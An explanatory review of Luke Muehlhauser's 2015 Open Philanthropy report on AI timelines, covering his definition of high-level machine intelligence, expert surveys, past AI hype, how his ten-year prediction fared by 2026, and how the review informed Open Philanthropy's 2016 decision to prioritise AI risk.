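# Luke Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review "What Do We Know about AI Timelines?"

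## What the review asked and what it concluded

*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) is a short review by Luke Muehlhauser of the evidence on when artificial intelligence would be able to do most human jobs. Forecasters call an estimate of that date, usually given with probabilities, an AI timeline. Muehlhauser wrote the review for the American funder Open Philanthropy, published it on 12 October 2015 and revised it three times in 2016. His answer to the question in the title was "Very little." He confidently predicted that such AI would not arrive within 10 years, a period that ended in October 2025, and gave a 70% chance that it would arrive between 10 and 120 years after the review.

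### The author, the funder and the versions

Muehlhauser came to the question from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had led since 2011. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, so it had a stake in the question. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he told MIRI's supporters that he would join GiveWell as a researcher on 1 June and continue to support MIRI with money and advice.

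Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership began in late 2011 as GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to the EA Forum entry on its history. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Muehlhauser still works there as managing director for AI governance and international policy, according to his staff profile (Coefficient Giving, *Luke Muehlhauser*).

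Open Philanthropy was interested in AI timelines because it was interested in AI risk. GiveWell's overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) considered it plausible that within the century software would perform many or even all of the cognitive tasks people perform. It discussed misuse, accidents and the loss of human control. It treated the date as highly uncertain and argued that, with so much at stake, extreme uncertainty favoured preparing. A funder reasoning this way needs to know whether an early arrival can be ruled out and roughly how much time its grants have to work, but not the exact year. Open Philanthropy had already started working on AI risk by then, since GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) dates the choice of AI risk as a priority to March 2015 and describes a grant of $1,186,000 for research in the field.

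The three revisions differ considerably in size. In the original text, Muehlhauser (2015) briefly described hardware extrapolation, a method of forecasting human-level AI by estimating when computers will affordably match the brain's computing power. In April 2016 he rewrote that part, added worked examples, and said he was inclined to give the method "very little weight". In May he added a summary of a companion study on past AI forecasts.

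The July change removed a phrase beginning "that experts and novices" from a quotation, probably because of an error that Katja Grace had reported publicly in May. A 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had found that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how a person had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it to record who was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. None of the revisions changed the wording of the review's conclusion.

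Muehlhauser did not do a literature search because he had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011 and felt he already knew where to find most of the best recent work. Much of that work came from AI Impacts, the research project of Grace and Paul Christiano, and he acknowledged that the review relied heavily on it. AI Impacts had built on earlier work by MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Kurzweil and Moravec. This approach was quick and probably sensible for a funder's internal question, but it gives readers one insider's view of a field in which most people had read each other's work.

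### What counts as high-level machine intelligence

Muehlhauser chose to forecast what machines will be able to do rather than how they will do it. The incentives to reach a useful capability are strong and fairly steady, but the design that will achieve it is hard to predict. For example, he says it is easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than what kind of chip will supply it.

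Muehlhauser described the capability using a term from a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means AI that can do "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". Because "most" and "typical" are vague, he proposed a four-part test. A machine is an HLMI if it can do 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, perform each at least as well as the median person paid to do it, learn each with six months of training or less, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that person.

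The cost limit is loose. If a worker costs $30 an hour, the machine can cost $300,000 an hour and still pass. The test is whether a machine can do the work at all, at a price a government or a large company might pay, so a machine could pass without putting anyone's wages at risk.

Muehlhauser pointed out that someone with a different worry should pick different numbers, and sketched two alternatives.

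| | HLMI test | For effects on the job market | For loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those listed | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis |
| Standard | Median paid worker | Median paid worker | Worker at the 90th percentile |
| Training | Up to 6 months | Up to 12 months | One month |
| Cost | Up to 10,000 times a human's | The same as a human's | Any |

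These milestones could easily be reached decades apart. A machine that is excellent at computer security and AI research but cannot cook would meet the criterion in the right-hand column but not the other two. Cheap automation of 70% of occupations could transform the economy even if the last quarter of occupations on the list remained unautomated for a generation.

Forecasts were hard to pool because few forecasters had said which threshold they meant, and Muehlhauser saw no clear way to combine answers that might be about radically different things. For example, one person might give a date for when AI can cheaply replace most workers, and another a date for when it can match nearly every worker at any price. The average of those two dates would not estimate when either would happen.

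Machines do not improve evenly across occupations, so with the bar set at 95%, a machine will probably be far beyond human level at many jobs by the time it reaches the median worker's level at the last one needed to pass. Muehlhauser wrote that AI might seem to "woosh" past milestones defined this way. AI could therefore become powerful enough to worry about before itqualifies as HLMI.

### Shortest paths, disruptions and gut feeling

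Muehlhauser considered expert surveys and hardware extrapolation, and neither gave him much confidence. He also described path-specific forecasting, which gives only a lower bound. The forecaster lists the abilities that current systems lack, imagines the shortest route by which researchers might supply them, and concludes that HLMI is at least that far off. In his example, the forecaster says that nobody is close to achieving hierarchical planning, long-term memory, or a way to join logical reasoning with statistical learning, so HLMI must be at least 20 years away.

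The argument is weak in its step from the list to the number. Nothing in the list implies 20 years rather than 8 or 50, and one breakthrough may supply several of the missing abilities at once. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had not seen anyone use much more than gut feeling to set such bounds, and that his own confidence that HLMI would not come within ten years rested partly on this kind of reasoning.

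His second illustration used video games. His imagined forecaster says that in 2015 the most general AI system could not beat the library of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, and that human-level play on every PlayStation 3 game would take at least another 15 years. The forecaster also asks to be told when a system has beaten *Grand Theft Auto V* using only the pixels on the screen. The Atari gap had mostly closed by 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 scored above a human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, though researchers trained it separately on each game and the full library has hundreds of titles. The PlayStation 3 forecast could be proved wrong only by a success before 2030, and the *Grand Theft Auto V* milestone had no date. No demonstration of either feat had become well known by the end of 2025.

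Over decades, events outside AI research may speed it up or stop it. Muehlhauser took his list of such disruptions from *When Will AI Be Created?*, a post he wrote for MIRI in 2013. Some would delay HLMI: an end to Moore's law (the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips), running out of easy discoveries, societal collapse, or a decision to stop, for instance because of widespread safety fears. Others would bring HLMI closer. Neuroscientists might work out the brain's algorithms for general intelligence, human enhancement might accelerate research in many fields, and quantum computing might help.

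The remaining item on the list was a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI. In 2015 Muehlhauser thought this had perhaps been happening while he was writing the 2013 post. He relied on Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, who said that several applications had crossed over "from laboratory research to economically valuable technologies". After that, a small gain in performance is worth a great deal of money, which funds more research and leads to further gains. Russell also said that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. If so, forecasters who extrapolate from the slow progress of the underfunded decades will tend to give dates that are too late.

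In Muehlhauser's experience, that argument did not change people's timelines, though one might expect it to. I think this is the most interesting passage in the review.

In conversation, Muehlhauser could sometimes identify why his estimate differed from someone else's. Occasionally he seemed to change the other person's mind about a component of the estimate, such as what past failed forecasts mean or how to extrapolate from years of low investment, but their overall estimate rarely changed. He concluded that the components might have been "epiphenomenal", meaning that they were by-products of the estimate and played no part in producing it. He added that this could also be true of his own forecasts.

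Published forecasts had the same defect. Virtually none explained its reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify which number in a model they disputed. Forecasters combined surveys and hardware trends with unstated intuition to arrive at a date. This makes it hard for a field to learn from its arguments, because winning one doesn't change the forecasts.

### The 10 to 120 year interval

Muehlhauser concluded that surveys and hardware trends suggested, "but only weakly", that HLMI was likely during the 21st century, and that only very wide intervals were appropriate for both experts and laypeople. His own 70% interval was "something like 10–120 years", which he called unstable and uncertain.

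In a footnote to the original text, Muehlhauser distinguished "unstable" from "uncertain." His answer was unstable because, if he forgot it and was asked again, he might say 15 to 90 years and would be just as likely to say 10 to 150. "Uncertain" refers to how much trust a probability deserves. He was highly confident in giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, but he might also give 50% to a major European war in the next 40 years with no clear sense of how to arrive at that number. His HLMI interval was uncertain in the same way as the war estimate.

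The interval runs from 2025 to 2135, counted from October 2015. It leaves a 30% probability outside, and Muehlhauser did not say how that 30% divides between earlier and later dates. An even split would put 15% before October 2025 and 15% after 2135 (or never). But a 15% chance, close to that of rolling a six on a die, is usually too high for people to "confidently predict" that something won't happen. If confidence means something like 95%, then at most 5% can fall before October 2025, which leaves at least 25% for after 2135 (or never).

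Both versions fit the remark about the 21st century. If, for simplicity, the 70% is spread evenly over the 110 years, about 48 points of it fall between late 2025 and the end of 2100. Adding the early tail, which is 15 points under the even split and 5 under the lopsided one, gives a 63% or 53% chance of HLMI by 2100. A more realistic curve, with more weight on the earlier decades, would raise both figures. The tension between the interval and the confident prediction is therefore small. It may be just rounding, since the lower end of the estimate could move from 10 to 15 years when the question was asked again.

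### How the ten-year prediction turned out

The prediction was right. No machine met the four-part test in October 2025, and none meets it in December 2026, though this is much clearer for manual work than for work at a computer.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful measure for computer work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in the month the ten years ended. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Evaluators had judged that model on only 218 of the projects, but its score would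 be 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

These figures do not show that AI would fail the desk-work part of Muehlhauser's test. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the evaluators capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. The test would allow a machine to spend 10,000 times the human price, or $6 million, and to have six months of training for the job. The July results also leave out every model released since. The index does show a very steep rise from a very low start, with most of the work still undone at ordinary prices.

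Whether a machine passes depends largely on manual occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists more than 800 occupations, so a machine may fail at about 40 and still pass. Cooks, roofers, plumbers, hairdressers, electricians and nursing assistants quickly add up to that number. Yet Newman (2026) observes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all the visible progress in AI is in knowledge work, while capable robots are mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. He warns that these videos can mislead because they may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

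Other accounts from 2026 agree. The most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have met in training but are highly likely to fail at anything else, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. As a sign of progress, it mentions a robot that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having been trained to. Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) quotes Chris Matthieu of RealSense, a maker of cameras for robots, as saying that most of the humanoid robots on show are either operated remotely by people or given very specific chores. Sales are growing fast nonetheless. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, and describes most of today's machines as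 research and showpiece models or early factory and warehouse workers.

These robots fall short even on the test's generous terms. A budget of 10,000 times a plumber's pay would buy any robot now on sale, and six months is long enough to train it on many pipes, but it would still tend to fail in a house it has never seen, which is where a plumber's next job is. Driving is the main exception among manual jobs. *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". But automating driving, or even a few dozen occupations, would not bring a machine near 95%.

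This evidence about robots is irrelevant to the loss-of-control version of the test, which includes no manual occupations. Muehlhauser's ten-year prediction was about HLMI, so its success is not evidence of how close AI is to outperforming strong professionals in computer security or AI research.

The absence of HLMI by 2025 is also weak evidence of Muehlhauser's skill as a forecaster. The median respondent in the Müller and Bostrom survey gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2024, so many people expected the same outcome. The result favours someone who had put 95% on "not by 2025" over someone who had put 85% on it by a ratio of only 1.12 to 1. It also changes his original interval only slightly. Removing the early tail and rescaling the rest raises his 70% for the years from 2025 to 2135 to between 74% and 82%, depending on how he divided the other 30% between earlier and later dates. A forecaster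 starting afresh in 2026 would learn far more from the jump in the Remote Labor Index, and from robots' trouble with unfamiliar kitchens, than from the passing of ten years.

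## What expert surveys and past predictions showed

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published their answers the following year, though according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), the companion study to his review, Muehlhauser reported that 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the 59% who predicted 50 years or less were wrong.

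The review describes this poll slightly inaccurately. Muehlhauser quoted a summary by Grace that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years, which can't be right if 27% said 20 years or less. The answer options, which seem to have been 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, probably explain the error. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the figures for these options as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. It labels them percentages, but they add up to 62 and are more likely to be head counts. If so, only one person chose an option below 20 years, and Grace's summary should have said "20 years or more".

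### The TOP100 survey

Muehlhauser set aside every survey but one. He wrote that most of the others had surveyed mainly people who were not AI scientists, mainly people who were already enthusiastic about human-level AI, or people chosen without any objective criterion, such as those who happened to attend a conference.

The choice of participants seems to matter a great deal, although the two surveys compared here also asked different questions. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people estimated the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. At a 2009 conference for researchers who work directly on general AI, 21 people gave a 50% chance of Nobel-level machine research by 2045.

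Muehlhauser kept TOP100, one part of Müller and Bostrom's own survey. In May 2013 they wrote to the 100 most cited living AI scientists, and 29 replied. They asked each scientist to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never".

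| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are later than the medians because answers could be far in the future but no earlier than 2012. If 28 of the 29 people had said 2050 and one had said 2690, the median would be 2050, the mean 2072 and the standard deviation nearly 120 years, which is close to the real result. Muehlhauser took the table to show wide disagreement among experts. The experts may well have disagreed widely, but one or two outliers could produce the same means and standard deviations.

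Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. Across all four groups they surveyed, 28 of 170 people ticked "never" for the 90% question. Counting those answers as later than any date would make the overall 90% median later than the published 2075. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, so including them would change the 50% dates little.

A larger worry is the 71 TOP100 scientists who didn't reply, since people who think the subject is foolish may not bother to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Müller and Bostrom had invited as part of another group, told them the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether the missing replies had skewed the results, they picked 17 of the 71 at random and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group's median and mean. Muehlhauser called this "some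 evidence" against a bias towards early dates, but admitted it wasn't much.

Two early answers are very little evidence about the scientists who hadn't responded. If those scientists were evenly divided around the published median, two answers would both fall before it a quarter of the time. Even if 70% of them expected later dates, this would happen 9% of the time. Fifteen of the 17 scientists who were pressed to respond still didn't, and they may be the ones with the strongest objections.

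Müller and Bostrom also sent their questionnaire to the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The 26 members who replied gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance, and this match with TOP100 offers some reassurance about that group's estimate. Attendees of conferences on general AI gave a median of 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which helps explain why the median for all groups together was also 2040. Keeping only TOP100 therefore moved the median from 2040 to 2050.

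### Grace's collection and the slipping date

Muehlhauser also used Grace's chart, which combined every published individual prediction she knew of with the survey results. The predictions clustered around 2040 to 2050 but ranged over about a century. Grace concluded that many of the forecasts must be wrong, though the collection as a whole might still be informative. She also saw two biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to enter the field, and forecasts of short timelines are more likely to be published.

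In the companion study, Muehlhauser sorted the collection's 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). He put the remainder at 29, but that would bring the total to 75. The correct figure is probably 19, which would fit both the total of 65 and the 70%.

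Contractors working with MIRI, Muehlhauser's former employer, assembled the original list. MIRI also created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser acknowledged that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

One of his doubts about the chart was that people may say 10 to 50 years when they have no idea. He suggested that anything under 10 seems too soon when nobody can see a path to the technology, and anything over 50 seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. If so, the forecast date should keep moving later as time passes. Looking at Grace's chart, he judged that the median forecast had moved about one year later per calendar year.

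Later surveys make it possible to test this. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues nearly the same questions several times, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares three rounds. The respondent counts for the HLMI question come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on a related subject.

| Survey | Answers on HLMI | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead | Date if it had slipped a year per year |
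|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 | 2068 |

The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports an even larger shift on the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

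These forecasts don't rule out part of Muehlhauser's suspicion, because all except the latest Metaculus figure, at eight years, still fall 10 to 50 years after the year they were made. People may be guessing dates within that range and adjusting them in response to AI news. Researchers also postponed their forecasts for 15 of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, and moved only three earlier.

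The surveys also showed that forecasts depend on how the question is asked, which TOP100 could not have revealed. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, so their date of 2050 would probably have been later if they had asked for probabilities.

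An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their HLMI is a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. They separately asked when machines could do every occupation by the same standard. The two milestones sound almost the same, yet the 50% dates for occupations were 2136 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, always more than 60 years later than for tasks. The wording hardly changed between rounds, so it can't explain why the HLMI date moved, but the gap between the two answers makes any single date hard to take seriously.

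In the review, Muehlhauser called for a survey roughly like TOP100 to be repeated every three to five years, with a better response rate and perhaps 300 scientists. The AI Impacts surveys were larger than he asked for. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, although only 15% of those invited took part, about half the TOP100 rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) describes much better protection against bias, including payments, an invitation that did not mention risk, and a comparison with what was known about non-respondents. For example, people with a first degree from Asia replied less often and expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

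AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but had not released the results by the end of October 2025. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 figure as the latest from a large expert survey.

A smaller, more recent survey comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and people with strong forecasting records. It ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on AI predictions. LEAP counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 date is 24 years after the survey, the same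 wait as in the 2023 survey. But the two surveys asked different groups different questions about different milestones, so the match doesn't show that the expected date is slipping by a year every year.

### How much hype there had been

In 2016 many people argued that current AI forecasts should be trusted less because the field had a history of overpromising. Muehlhauser wrote the companion study to find out whether the history supported this argument. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many famous predictions.

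Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and some prominent researchers did make overly optimistic predictions in that period. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1967 another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. The mathematician I. J. Good later pushed back his own forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, 16 years away, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, 24 years away.

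Muehlhauser thought people often exaggerated other predictions from the period. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he said people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser concluded that Simon might not have meant anything like HLMI.

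This defence is not very convincing. People would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at every job, as long as the machines' lead was smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon also introduced his prediction with the word "technologically" and discussed economics separately afterwards. Under the review's own test, which allows a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as a worker, his sentence looks very much like a forecast of HLMI by 1980.

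Muehlhauser had a stronger case about Minsky. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and, according to the historian Pamela McCorduck, wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot featured in the article, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

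Nobody can settle the matter without the rebuttal, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy. Minsky later said he had believed in a range of four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky's 1967 statement shows he was very optimistic.

The Michie poll is the best evidence of how typical these men were. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents in the poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in MIRI's collection. The median respondent chose 50 years, longer than the TOP100 median of 37. The poll came at the end of the boom, when some of the enthusiasm had probably faded, but it suggests that a few prominent optimists have come to represent a field that was more cautious than they were.

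Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, set off another AI boom in the early 1980s. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser judged that the excitement was mostly about commercial products and had little to do with HLMI. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could end in a collapse.

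Part of Muehlhauser's evidence was that Grace's collection contains only three individual predictions of HLMI made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computer hardware. But he considered the same collection too narrow to support strong conclusions, and it may contain so few predictions from those years only because nobody searched the right places. The researchers' statements from the time are better evidence for his view.

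### Whether a careful reader could have known

Muehlhauser then considered whether he would have believed the optimists in the 1960s. He read *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI, expecting little because he doubted that a scholar of Heidegger would have much to teach computer scientists. He found its criticisms largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight". AI researchers had mostly ignored the report, and those who responded often misrepresented it. Muehlhauser did not say which arguments had impressed him.

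The other sceptics Muehlhauser cites were more respected by engineers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Two years later he said machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 event, the AI pioneer John McCarthy told John Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

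Muehlhauser guessed that he might well have been persuaded by Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admitted that he could not know this, because he read Dreyfus already knowing what happened in the next 50 years. He also chose whom to read after the outcome was clear, which makes the sceptics easier to recognise than they would have been in 1965.

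The history gives little support for discounting AI forecasts by a standard amount, an idea that Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky discussed in 2016. There was one period of hype about human-level AI, and a small number of people made its most extreme predictions. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. These predictions covered only months, so they don't show that forecasts of HLMI are also too late, but discounting the short-term predictions for hype would have made them less accurate.

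### The trouble with scoring old forecasts

Muehlhauser called a 2012 study by Mullins the most exhaustive retrospective analysis of technology forecasts he had seen. He cited it as a reason to expect experts to be poor at forecasting HLMI. Because the study also found that extrapolating measured trends usually gives more accurate forecasts than expert judgement or any other method, he turned from the surveys to trends in computer hardware.

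By 2019 Muehlhauser had become much less sure that he could learn anything from such studies. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He had also commissioned a follow-up from the Mullins researchers, completed in 2018. He found it difficult to learn much from any of the results, largely because the old forecasts were too vague to score. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored. But a 1964 prediction said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and he could not say whether a program that played excellent chess and did nothing else would count.

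Even when the wording was clear, forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and without that nobody can tell whether being right half the time is good or bad. It was also usually impossible to tell how hard the questions had been. One remedy is to compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of random guessing, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the comparisons in the 2018 follow-up or in a 2013 paper based on the same data and analysis as the 2012 study.

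This weakens the ranking of methods that the review took from Mullins. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only where someone has measured one, as with population or fuel efficiency, and such quantities often change smoothly. Experts are also asked about inventions that have no track record. Trend forecasts might therefore score better because they deal with easier questions. This also removes some of the support for the view that experts forecast poorly, but it is no reason to trust the surveys, since nobody has shown that experts forecast well either.

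This weakens the review's conclusion only slightly, because by April 2016 Muehlhauser had already decided to give hardware extrapolation very little weight. His own ten-year prediction meets the standards he set out in 2019 fairly well. He defined HLMI precisely enough for others to check the prediction, but he didn't give it an exact probability. His 70% interval implies only that he put the chance of HLMI within ten years at about 30% or less.

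## How the review informed the 2016 decision to prioritise AI risk

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy, which he ran, planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. He published the post on 6 May, seven months after the review, and linked to the review and the companion study. He left the full reasons for the decision to a later post. This one dealt mainly with how soon AI might change the world on a very large scale.

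### A looser milestone than HLMI

Karnofsky used a milestone of his own, transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- AI can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition.
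- AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI drives such a transition itself.

He thought HLMI would probably fit the second description, but that AI with far narrower abilities could also be transformative. For example, a system that reads scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do few other jobs. Transformative AI should therefore usually arrive no later than HLMI.

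Cost is an exception, because Karnofsky's second description requires a machine to cost about as much as a worker. A machine that did every job for $300,000 an hour would meet Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI, but it would be transformative only if someone found a use, such as research, that was worth the price.

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036). He called this view "moderately robust and stable", meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield an estimate of at least 10%. He was highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. He gave no upper limit and no date for a 50% chance.

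Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas without the estimate, but that the estimate was important to ranking it as highly as he planned to.

### What Karnofsky took from Muehlhauser

Karnofsky began with surveys. He considered TOP100 the most useful one available, for the reasons Muehlhauser had given. Its median and mean dates for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2024 and 2034, both fell within his 20-year window.

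He then listed his doubts about the survey and said most of them echoed Muehlhauser's. His main doubt was that respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also suspected that they had overlooked how fast their field was growing. He quoted "one prominent AI researcher" on industry's recent investment as evidence of that growth, and the review credits the same remark to Stuart Russell.

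Hardware extrapolation carried even less weight. Karnofsky took the review to imply that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. He agreed with Muehlhauser that this was a poor guide to what AI would be able to do. Muehlhauser rewrote that part of the review in April, possibly in preparation for the post.

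The companion study helped Karnofsky answer the objection that past false alarms were a reason to discount researchers' forecasts heavily. He accepted that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. But he saw little evidence of such optimism after the mid-1970s. He concluded that the forecasts should be discounted somewhat because people are usually enthusiastic about their own field, but that the history gave little reason to discount them further.

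This was probably Muehlhauser's most useful contribution to the post. The surveys and hardware trends only weakly supported the estimate, whereas the objection about false alarms could have undermined any forecast that relied on researchers' judgement.

### The technical advisers

Karnofsky put much more weight on detailed discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All three were early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

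The advisers had spent several months listing "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that AI researchers had not reproduced. Three other young researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. Karnofsky did not publish the list, but he reported that it was not clearly long and that several problems might share a solution. None clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Taken together, the participants' estimates suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the figure Karnofsky adopted.

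Like the path-specific forecasting in the review, this exercise started from a list of missing abilities. The review's forecasting led to an estimate of at least 20 years, but the advisers concluded that transformative AI might take less than 20.

The advisers' technical views have held up well. Karnofsky wrote that further work on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, might solve many of the problems, and the leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning. His example of a problem that might slow the field dramatically was unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), which became the basis of large language models within a few years.

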